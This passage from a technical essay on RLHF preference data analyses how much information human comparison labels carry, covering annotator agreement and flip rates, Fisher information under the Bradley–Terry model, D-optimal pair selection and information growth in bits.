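A label that is both predictable and noisy carries even less information. Suppose a learner is 90% sure which answer the target implies, and the annotator has a flip rate of 0.16. The expected answer appears 77% of the time, so the entropy of the label is 0.78 bits, compared with 0.47 for an annotator who never errs. But 0.64 bits of that come from the annotator's errors, which leaves 0.14 bits about the target. A developer who looks only at log loss would find the noisier labels harder to predict and might wrongly conclude that they are more informative.

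### From agreement rates to flip rates

Developers rarely know the flip rate, because they would need the right answers to measure it. They can often measure how frequently two annotators agree. If both have the same flip rate and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = (1−ε)² + ε², which gives ε = (1 − √(2a−1))/2.

OpenAI found an agreement rate of about 73% for InstructGPT. At that rate, the flip rate is 0.16 and a label carries at most 0.36 bits about the answer the target implies, so a million labels carry at most about 360,000 bits.

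More time and expertise don't necessarily lead to more agreement. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, people in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. For *TaP* (2025), annotators compared 300 sampled pairs of chatbot responses, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons and agreed with their own earlier answers 68.0% of the time overall.

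| Study | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied flip rate | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Different annotators, chatbot responses | about 80% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Different annotators, chatbot responses | 72.6% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| *GDPval* | Different experts, professional work | 71% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people three days apart | 68.0% | 0.20 | 0.28 |

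The last two columns are rough conversions because they treat every disagreement as a pair of opposite answers. Where annotators could call a tie, some disagreements were between a tie and a winner. The three-day study is also small, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

A flip rate is easier to obtain when there are reference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several annotation methods with an existing set of careful human labels. People working without AI tools matched those labels 81% and 76% of the time in the two reported sets of results. If the reference labels are correct, the flip rates are 19% and 24%, and the ceilings are 0.30 and 0.20 bits. When a language model made the labels using human guidance and relevant retrieved examples, the match rates rose to 93% and 84%, which roughly doubles the ceilings to 0.63 and 0.37 bits.

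The conversion from agreement to flip rate fails if annotators make the same mistakes. *TaP* found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. If their errors were independent, their flip rate would be only about 5%. But language models learn from much the same text and may share biases. Jha tested three of them as judges and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed their verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons. Two judges that both favour the first response will often agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

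### Filtering and flipped labels

Developers can raise agreement by discarding the answers that disagree. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent open collections of human preferences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three to five answers per pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

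The raw answers had a kappa of 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Discarding the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it further to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890 for 40,476 pairs after similar filtering of outliers and large disagreements.

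The higher agreement figures cover only the answers left after filtering, so they are not evidence that annotators had become more consistent. Keeping the three most similar answers out of five would raise agreement even among people answering at random. The pairs left after filtering are also likely to be those with obvious answers, so filtering reduces noise but may make the remaining labels more predictable.

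It can also discard usable evidence. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero and the pair is lost. But if the annotators err independently with the same flip rate, a two-to-one vote is as informative as a single label, because one vote on each side cancels out. With a flip rate of 0.16, the majority in such a vote is right 84% of the time, so the discarded vote would have given a learner with no prior expectation about the answer 0.36 bits.

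Reward models can remain accurate when labels are very noisy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on the altered data. Accuracy changed little until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

The bit count falls much faster than accuracy. If the original labels had a flip rate of 0.16, flipping another 30% of them raises it to 0.36 and lowers the ceiling from 0.36 bits to 0.05. Accuracy falls less because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. Shen and colleagues found that as they added noise, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, mostly without crossing it. That shift would change log loss but has little effect on accuracy. With tens of thousands of labels, even 0.05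 bits each can be enough to learn which response should score higher in most pairs.

The retained percentages also look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy even if it learned nothing.

### Errors or real differences

All of these ceilings treat disagreement as error, but people can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 84% of people prefer the long answer about bread dough, 16% prefer the short one, and everyone reports their preference perfectly. Two randomly chosen people will then agree 73% of the time, exactly as often as two people who share a preference and have a flip rate of 0.16. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether people made errors or wanted different things.

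There is good evidence that some disagreement between annotators is real. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reviewed 100 contested examples from each of two datasets and sorted the causes. Annotators disagreed over the right length and format for an answer and over when a model should refuse a request. In creative requests, the choice often came down to taste. None of these differences is obviously a mistake. Earlier work had shown that annotators prefer longer responses on average, but the paper found that individuals frequently disagreed about length.

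Jha compared experts with crowdworkers in MultiPref, where two of each labelled every comparison. On 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. In 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners. Jha therefore argues that annotators are not just making noisy measurements of the same quantity.

The 9.2% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If any two annotators agree with probability a and all disagreement is independent error, two unanimous pairs will contradict each other in (1−a)²/(2a²) of cases, which is also 9.2% when a = 0.7. This comparison is rough because MultiPref's annotators could call ties. But the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all comparisons, ties included, so agreement was low enough for errors to explain the contradictions.

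A better test of whether disagreement comes from different preferences or from error is to ask the same person twice. People with stable but different preferences should agree with themselves much more often than with others, while the two rates should be similar if disagreement is mostly error. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is no higher than the usual rates between different people, which suggests error or unstable preferences. But the participants were judging responses about their own lives, and nobody else judged the same pairs, so the study can't compare the two rates directly.

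People may give some inconsistent answers because they have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, where the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. It classed 57% of the inconsistent cases as "non-attitudes", where the content gave people little reason to have a stable opinion. For example, one person gave ratings of 47 and later 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. The paper classed another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot, as when someone gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such cases are. A flip rate has no clear meaning for these answers because there is no settled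 preference for the label to contradict.

### What the label is about

If disagreement is real, the information in a label depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. In the 84–16 example, suppose the target is the individual annotator's own preference. The annotator reports it perfectly, so H(label given the target) is zero and the label can carry a full bit. But the developer then has to learn each new annotator's preferences, and labels from other people help only to the extent that they share the same tastes.

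If the target is the majority's preference, the 16% who prefer short answers have the same effect as errors, and the ceiling is again 0.36 bits.

The target can also be the share of people who prefer each response. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, treating the annotator as a random draw from the population, so the probability of a label is the share of people who would give it. If a learner starts out considering every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, the first label carries 0.28 bits about the true share. With this target, the learner needs the minority's answers, because without them it would conclude that everyone prefers the long answer.

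Liu and colleagues also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the phrase a numerical value that developers can use in training. It also changes the question, because annotators have to estimate what other people prefer as well as decide what they prefer themselves.

### What averaging gains and loses

When disagreement comes from error, the majority of several labels for the same pair is more reliable than a single label. With a flip rate of 0.16, the majority of three annotators is wrong 7% of the time, and the majority of five 3%. Each stored label becomes more informative, but each bit takes more human judgements. Three votes on one pair carry about 0.71 bits about the right answer, if the learner had no expectation beforehand. The same three judgements spread over three different pairs could carry up to 1.09 bits. Repeated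 labels are most useful when a developer needs to be sure about particular pairs, such as those in a test set.

When people's preferences really differ, taking the majority vote discards information that the developer may need. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in one pair and 95% prefer it in another. With a hundred or so annotators per pair, the majority will almost certainly favour the first response both times, so the two stored labels will be identical. The developer could have used the vote counts to estimate reward gaps of about 0.4 for the first pair and 2.9 for the second. Storing the share of votes for the first response, 0.60 or 0.95, preserves this difference, though it still doesn't record who preferred what.

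*Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts two traditions that correspond to these cases. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's reliability and uses it to infer a single correct label. More recent work trains models to predict the whole distribution of people's judgements, on the view that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences.

Averages over many comparisons can be very stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. These figures show that the average is reproducible, but there may still be a lot of disagreement over individual pairs, whether from errors or different tastes.

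Jha found something similar when he ranked the six models in MultiPref. The experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking, despite contradicting each other on individual comparisons. He warns that this is partly luck, since two of the models were so close that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. He estimates that switching between the two groups would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A reward model trains on individual comparisons, so it might learn different things from the two groups even if their rankings match.

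Developers can also use the disagreement as a signal. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, using the level of agreement between annotators to measure how strong each preference was. This raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, although each pair needed several annotators. Response times, which can reveal the strength of a preference in simple choices, worked poorly here. The researchers suggest this was because annotators also had to rate and explain their choices, which added time unrelated to the strength of their preference.

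## Fisher information in the Bradley–Terry model

If annotators pick the long answer about bread dough in 75 of 100 comparisons, a developer will estimate a reward gap of 1.1, but the true gap could easily be 0.9 or 1.4. Fisher information measures the precision of such an estimate, and it has a simple formula under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Deriving the formula

A label tells the developer about the gap Δ only if a different gap would have made that label more or less likely. Fisher information therefore starts from the slope of the label's log-probability as Δ changes. If the first response wins, the log-probability is ln p and its slope is (dp/dΔ)/p. If the first response loses, the log-probability is ln(1−p) and its slope is −(dp/dΔ)/(1−p). These slopes average to zero over the two outcomes, so statisticians square them before averaging. Writing J for Fisher information, to keep it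 apart from mutual information,

J(Δ) = p × [(dp/dΔ)/p]² + (1−p) × [(dp/dΔ)/(1−p)]²

= (dp/dΔ)² × [1/p + 1/(1−p)]

= (dp/dΔ)² / [p(1−p)].

This formula holds for any smooth relationship between the gap and the probability of winning. Its numerator is the squared slope of that relationship, and its denominator is the variance of the 0-or-1 label.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) and 1−p = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Differentiating p gives

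dp/dΔ = e^(−Δ)/(1 + e^(−Δ))² = p(1−p).

The slope happens to equal the variance, so one factor cancels:

J(Δ) = [p(1−p)]² / [p(1−p)] = p(1−p).

Since p(1−p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the information is greatest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2, that is, when the gap is zero.

### Why near-ties tell the most about the gap

A small change in the gap is easier to detect near a tie than when one response is a strong favorite. Suppose a developer collects 100 labels for one pair, and the gap in favor of the first response is 0.1 larger than they thought. If they thought the pair was tied, the first response will win 52.5 times on average instead of 50. The number of wins typically varies by about 5, so the shift is half the size of the random variation. If they thought the first response would win 99% of the time, it will win 99.09 times on average instead of 99. The random variation is only about 1 win, but the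 shift is less than a tenth of that.

The table gives the information in one label and the number of labels needed to match the precision of a single label from a tied pair.

| Reward gap (Δ) | Probability that the favourite wins (p) | Information per label, p(1−p) | Labels needed, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1.04 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 1.3 |
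| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 2.8 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 25 |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 250 |

The information barely changes between a tie and a 60–40 split, so a developer gains almost nothing by looking for perfectly tied pairs.

These figures apply only to the gap. The Fisher information about the probability p is 1/[p(1−p)], which is lowest at a tie. With 100 labels, a developer can estimate p to within about 5 percentage points for a tied pair and 1 point for a pair at 99%. But near certainty, a small error in p is a large error in the gap, because going from 99% to 99.9% takes an increase of 2.3 in the gap, as much as going from 50% to 91%.

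### Standard errors

Fisher information adds up over independent labels, so n labels for one pair give n × p(1−p). The inverse of this total is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of the gap can have (the Cramér–Rao bound), and the maximum likelihood estimate comes close to it when there are many labels. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is therefore about

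1/√(n × p(1−p)).

For a near-tie, 100 labels give a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.20, and halving it to 0.10 takes 400 labels. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so if 100 annotators split evenly, the score gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.39. The first response's true chance of winning would then be between 40% and 60%.

In the bread dough example, 75 wins in 100 give an estimated gap of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to a 66% to 83% chance of winning. To get a standard error of 0.20, the developer would need 133 labels for this pair, 526 for a pair with a 95% win rate and about 2,500 for a pair with a 99% win rate.

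Developers usually collect one or a few labels for each of many pairs, rather than hundreds for a single pair. They rely on the responses having attributes in common, so that each label also helps predict the others.

### Rewards that depend on several attributes

Suppose the reward for an answer about bread dough is a weighted sum of two attributes, its length and its technical detail:

reward = w1 × length + w2 × detail.

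The developer wants to learn the weights w1 and w2. If the two answers differ by x1 in length and x2 in detail, the reward gap is Δ = w1x1 + w2x2. Increasing w1 changes the gap by x1 times the increase, so a label's information is x1² × p(1−p) about w1 and, likewise, x2² × p(1−p) about w2.

The developer also needs to know whether the labels can separate the two weights. If the longer answer is always the more technical one, annotators' choices can't show which attribute they like. The information therefore takes the form of a matrix. One label contributes

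p(1−p) × x xᵀ,

where x xᵀ is a table with rows (x1², x1x2) and (x1x2, x2²). The off-diagonal entries show how much the label mixes up the two weights. The developer adds the matrices for all the labels and inverts the total. The diagonal of the inverse gives the best attainable variance for each weight.

The first factor in this formula, x xᵀ, depends on how different the responses are, and doubling every difference quadruples it. The second, p(1−p), depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a pair with a predictable outcome to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, note that comparing an item with itself carries no information. Its outcome is as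 uncertain as possible, but x is zero. Increasing one factor often decreases the other, since very different responses tend to have large reward gaps, which make the outcome more predictable. This is one reason the best comparison for learning the weights isn't always a near-tie.

Real reward models use many more attributes, and nobody chooses them by hand. The final layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of numbers that the rest of the network produces from the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, list how many of these numbers several language models produce, including 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the developer treats the rest of the network as fixed, the formula applies to the weights of the final layer. Each label gives information about only one combination of weights, so estimating 4,096 weights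 separately takes at least 4,096 labels without other assumptions. The formula ignores any changes training makes to the earlier layers, and Liu, Shi and Sun say that the quality of such approximations for deep networks has not been fully studied.

### D-optimal design

A developer who can afford 100 labels has to decide which pairs to show annotators. In the simplest version of the example, every answer is either long or short and either technical or plain, so each attribute difference is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose both weights are close to zero, so every comparison is nearly a coin toss and p(1−p) is about 1/4. The table compares three ways of using the 100 labels.

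| Pairs shown to annotators | Information matrix (rows) | Determinant | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long technical answers against short plain ones | (25, 25), (25, 25) | 0 | Cannot be estimated separately |
| 50 pairs that differ only in length, 50 only in detail | (12.5, 0), (0, 12.5) | 156 | 0.28 |
| 50 long technical against short plain, 50 long plain against short technical | (25, 0), (0, 25) | 625 | 0.20 |

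The developer learns only the sum of the two weights from the first set of pairs. The second set lets the developer estimate each weight separately, but each label gives information about only one of them, whereas every label in the third set gives information about both. Adding the results of the third set's two kinds of comparison isolates the effect of length, and subtracting them isolates the effect of detail.

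D-optimal design means choosing the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. For two weights, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal ones, so it is large when the labels carry a lot of information about both weights and let us tell their effects apart. A 95% confidence region for the two weights is an ellipse whose area is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. The third set of pairs gives an ellipse with half the area of the second set's. No choice of 100 pairs can do better than the third set here, because no diagonal entry can exceed 25 and the determinant of an information matrix can't exceed the product of its diagonal entries.

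The advantage of varying both attributes depends on where the noise comes from. In *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020), Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues study paired comparisons with normally distributed noise. When people have no preference and the noise is the same for every pair, the D-optimal pairs differ in every attribute, as in the example. They also consider a model in which each attribute adds noise only if the two options differ in it. In that model, pairs that differ in both attributes are noisier, which exactly cancels their advantage.

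Other criteria summarise the matrix differently. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimal design minimises the variance of predictions for new responses. Shen, Sun and Ton prefer D-optimality because it avoids inverting a large matrix and doesn't require the developer to specify which responses the model will have to score. The choice of units also doesn't affect which set of pairs is D-optimal. For example, measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words changes the determinant by the same factor for every set. However, the determinant is zero for every set with too few labels, so it can't rank those sets. To avoid this, the paper describes a variant that adds a small amount of prior information about every weight.

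A more basic difficulty is that p(1−p) depends on the weights, which the developer doesn't know yet. If both weights are 2.2, a long technical answer beats a short plain one 98.8% of the time, so half the labels in the third set of pairs carry very little information, and the determinant falls from 625 to 30. Replacing that half with pairs that differ only in length, where the favourite wins 90% of the time, raises the determinant to 56. Statisticians therefore call a design "locally" D-optimal when it is optimal for particular values of the weights. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment first to estimate the weights roughly. Shen, Sun and Ton use the current reward model's predictions in place of the true probabilities and update them after each round of labels.

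Kahle and colleagues also work out which pairs to compare when the goal is to estimate a separate score for each item. For three answers with equal scores, the D-optimal design divides the labels equally among the three pairs. But if the scores are 2.2, 1.1 and 0, their conditions imply that half the labels should compare the top two answers and half should compare the bottom two. The best answer would beat the worst 90% of the time, and the developer can estimate the gap between them more efficiently by adding the estimates of the two smaller gaps.

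A precise reward estimate is also only a means to a better language model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that most work on optimal design for preference data aims to learn the preferences or the reward model, and instead chooses pairs for the quality of the resulting language model. These aims can differ because an error in the weight for technical detail, for example, does little harm if the language model's answers all contain about the same amount of it.

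### What the formulas assume

The formula p(1−p) depends on the Bradley–Terry curve correctly linking the reward gap to the probability of winning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the curve follows if the noise in the difference between two scores has a logistic distribution with a scale of one. This distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normally distributed noise instead. Its information also peaks at a tie but falls more slowly away from it. By the formula in Graßhoff and colleagues, a pair at 99% therefore needs about 9 times as many labels as a tie, compared with 25 times under Bradley–Terry.

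The link also has to be the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. In one example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A would have about 120 wins and B about 128. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by total wins, so it would put B first even though most annotators prefer A to B. More labels would shrink the standard errors and make the wrong ranking look more certain.

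Xing also tested the hypothesis that some set of scores could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, he rejected it at the 1% level. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. The result was also weaker when he counted ties as half a win for each side. The Bradley–Terry model therefore seems to be a good approximation for ranking those models. The votes combine many different prompts and people, however, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model fits individual responses.

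Information adds up over labels only if the labels are independent. Suppose 400 labels for a near-tie come from 20 groups of 20 annotators, each group with a different trainer. If labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the score difference is 0.17 instead of 0.10, so the 400 labels are worth about 138 independent ones. Labels split from a single ranking aren't independent either, though Fang and colleagues note that analysts can treat them as if they were. This can still give good estimates of the scores, but the usual standard errors will be wrong.

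Standard errors can also mislead if the developer decides when to stop by looking at the results. Someone who keeps collecting labels until one response is ahead by two standard errors will eventually declare a winner even if the pair is tied.

The formula for the standard error can fail when there are few labels. If a response wins all its comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of its score is infinite, because a higher score always fits the data better. When one response in a pair is preferred 95% of the time, it wins every comparison in 36% of samples of 20 labels, while the formula gives a standard error of about 1. Fang and colleagues describe the general condition for finite estimates, which is that for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Developers can avoid infinite estimates by adding a penalty for extreme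 scores, though this introduces some bias.

A large dataset isn't necessarily a large sample in this sense, because the number of unknowns may be large too. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves that estimates under the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model and several others become normally distributed as the data grow, and derives formulas for their variances. These results hold under conditions on the number of comparisons and how they connect the items. They concern a fixed list of items with one score each, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

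Finally, the formulas assume that all annotators share one reward and follow it equally consistently. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that give each annotator a reliability β, which multiplies the reward gap. A label's information about the gap is then β² × p(1−p), so an annotator with half the reliability provides a quarter as much information at a tie. Xing estimated such multipliers from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The multipliers ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so at a tie, one label from the person with the highest would carry as much information as 36 from the person with the lowest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot responses, so the range for preference labels could be quite different.

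If annotators want different things, the estimated gap can have a small standard error and still describe none of them. Suppose half of them prefer long answers by a gap of 2.2 and the other half prefer short answers by the same gap. Together they will choose each answer about half the time, so after 400 labels from different annotators, the developer will estimate a gap close to zero with a standard error of 0.10.

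## How Fisher information converts into bits

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label for a pair with equal rewards has one bit of entropy and the highest possible Fisher information about the reward gap, 1/4. Yet it may reduce a developer's uncertainty about the gap by only a few hundredths of a bit. The expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the gap, which depends on how uncertain the developer was beforehand, and Fisher information does not take that into account.

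Converting Fisher information into bits requires a prior, which describes the developer's uncertainty before the label arrives. Suppose the prior for the gap is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. With τ = 0.5, the developer is 95% sure that the first response would win between 27% and 73% of the time.

### One label about one gap

The prior is symmetric, so the developer considers each response equally likely to win, and the label's entropy is one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The label's information about the gap is this entropy minus the entropy the label would still have for someone who knew the gap.

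Near a tie, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is p(1−p) = 1/4, so p is about 1/2 + Δ/4. The entropy of a two-way outcome falls below its peak by about 2(p − 1/2)² nats. Putting these together gives

H(Y | Δ) ≈ ln 2 − 2(Δ/4)² = ln 2 − Δ²/8 nats.

The average of Δ² under the prior is τ², so

I(Δ; Y) ≈ τ²/8 nats ≈ 0.18τ² bits.

At τ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.045 bits, and the exact value is 0.041. The other 0.96 bits of the label's entropy come from randomness in the annotator's choice.

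This is a case of a general rule that Kujala (2016) proves in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*. When little uncertainty remains, an observation provides about half the variance times the Fisher information, in nats. Here that is ½ × τ² × ¼. The rule also covers priors with a nonzero mean. If the developer expects a gap of 2.2, again with τ = 0.5, the Fisher information is 0.09 and the label provides about 0.016 bits.

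Multiplying by the prior variance also cancels the units. On the Elo scale, where one unit of the gap is about 174 points, Fisher information at a tie is 0.0000083 per squared point. The prior standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 87 points, and the product of the information and the variance is the same as before.

The approximation fails when the prior is wide, because no label can carry more than one bit.

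| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Information in one label (bits) | 0.18τ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 18 |

With a wide prior, most of the possible gaps are large, so the better response nearly always wins and the label identifies it. The outcome is uncertain only when the gap is within a few units of zero. The area under the curve of H(Y | Δ) is 4.75, and the height of the prior at zero is 0.4/τ. The average of H(Y | Δ) is therefore about their product, 1.9/τ bits, and the label provides about 1 − 1.9/τ bits.

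*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a model that represents a person's tastes as a point on a map of items. When both items are equally likely to win, the guaranteed information rises toward one bit as the product of the learner's uncertainty and the person's consistency grows.

A person's consistency sets the scale for measuring τ. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, multiply the reward gap by a coefficient β, which is zero for someone who chooses at random. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling τ, so it roughly quadruples the information when τ is small. In that case, a developer who assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1 will overestimate the information about fourfold. In their simulations, overestimating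 β did more harm than underestimating it, because the learner gave too much weight to people's mistakes.

They also found that comparisons taught more than demonstrations when β was low and less when it was high. The one-bit limit may be part of the reason, because a comparison can't carry more than one bit even when the person is very consistent, but a demonstration can.

### Repeated labels

Fisher information adds up over independent labels, but bits about the gap do not. Suppose τ = 1. The precision of the prior, which is one divided by its variance, is 1, and each near-tie label adds 1/4. After n labels the variance is about 1/(1 + n/4). The entropy of a normal distribution is ½ log2(2πe × variance), so the labels have together provided about

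½ log2(1 + n/4) bits.

That is 2.35 bits after 100 labels and 3.99 after 1,000. The true averages are slightly lower, about 2.2 and 3.8, because this prior also includes gaps that are not near-ties. The 100 labels have a joint entropy of about 89 bits, nearly all of it from wavering.

The total grows slowly because only the number of wins, not their order, carries information about the gap. With 100 labels there are 101 possible counts, which can carry at most 6.7 bits. Chance also makes nearby counts hard to tell apart, so 48 wins and 52 wins are nearly the same evidence. The number of possible counts grows as n, but the random variation in the count grows as √n, so the number of results the developer can tell apart grows only as √n. The total in bits is the logarithm of that number, so it grows as ½ log2 n.

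Each additional bit corresponds to halving the standard error, which takes four times as many labels. Going from 100 labels to 400 therefore adds only about one bit. The hundredth label adds about 0.007 bits and the thousandth about 0.0007.

### Several parameters

If the reward depends on d weights and the labels are informative about all of them, each doubling of the data eventually adds half a bit per weight, so the total grows like (d/2) log2 n. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, established this growth rate for a broad class of models. They showed that the log probability a Bayesian learner assigns to n observations falls short of the true log probability by (d/2) log n plus a constant, on average.

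The learner that predicted a win for the long answer with probability (L + 1)/(n + 2) illustrates the result with one parameter. Its total log loss over ten labels was 2.1 bits higher than if it had known that long answers win 90% of the time, and over 1,000 labels the difference would be only 5.4 bits. Averaging the expected extra loss over the prior gives the mutual information between the parameters and the labels.

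Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, gives an explicit constant that includes half the average logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Doubling the Fisher information of every label therefore adds d/2 bits, as much as doubling the number of labels.

Clarke and Barron's result assumes independent observations from the same source. It applies to a developer who draws pairs at random from a fixed pool, but not to one who chooses each pair based on earlier answers. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtain a comparable result for dependent observations from a changing source. Kujala proves a looser limit of d log n plus a constant that holds however the learner chooses its questions. This limit requires the parameters to lie within a bounded range and the log-probability of every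 answer to change gradually with them.

The formula (d/2) log2 n is also meaningful only with enough data. For 4,096 weights and 1,000 labels it gives about 20,000 bits, twenty times the 1,000 bits the labels could carry. Banerjee notes that a model may have thousands of coefficients while the data are informative about only a few combinations of them. He proposes an "effective dimension", the total information divided by ½ log n, to measure how many parameters' worth of learning has taken place. In models with normal noise and an unlimited number of parameters, the total information can grow as a power of n, because more data always makes it possible to estimate fainter influences.

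### Adaptive questions

A developer who repeats one comparison learns less each time. Choosing a new comparison after each answer can help, but how much depends on how often annotators err when two responses are nearly tied.

Suppose an annotator has an ideal answer length between 0 and 1,024 words, with every length equally likely, and always picks the answer closer to that length. Comparing a 256-word answer with a 768-word one shows whether the ideal is below or above 512. The developer can then halve the remaining range with another comparison. Each comparison provides one bit, and ten comparisons locate the ideal to within one word.

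*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this to items with known positions in d-dimensional space, where a person prefers whichever item is closer to their own ideal point. The positions rule out most rankings. A hundred items have 100! possible orders, which would take at least 525 comparisons to tell apart. If the items lie on a two-dimensional map, only about 12 million orders are possible, and the minimum falls to 24 comparisons. Binary search attains the corresponding minimum in one dimension, but in higher dimensions the minimum is generally impossible to attain.

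The algorithm adds items one at a time and compares only pairs whose order doesn't follow from earlier answers. On average, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to d log n for n items. If the developer picks pairs at random instead, identifying the ranking takes almost all possible comparisons, or nearly 4,950 for a hundred items.

Even perfect answers reduce the error slowly when there are many dimensions. Canal and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, the mean squared error after i answers cannot fall faster than 2^(−2i/d). In ten dimensions, repeatedly halving the typical error takes at least ten answers per halving.

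Suppose the annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, no matter how close the two options are. The developer can no longer discard half the range after each answer. Instead, they multiply the probability of every length on the side the annotator indicated by 1.8 and every length on the other side by 0.2, then ask about the new median. There is always a median to ask about, so every answer provides the same 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits. Gaining ten bits takes about 19 answers on average.

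An earlier theorem that Kujala describes applies here. If some question always offers the same expected gain, a learner who always picks the best next question will achieve that gain per answer in the long run, and no other strategy can beat it. But this requires that each answer is flipped independently at the fixed rate. If an annotator makes the same mistake every time a pair comes up, the developer can't correct it by asking again. For such persistent errors, Jamieson and Nowak offer a version of their algorithm that finds an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n comparisons.

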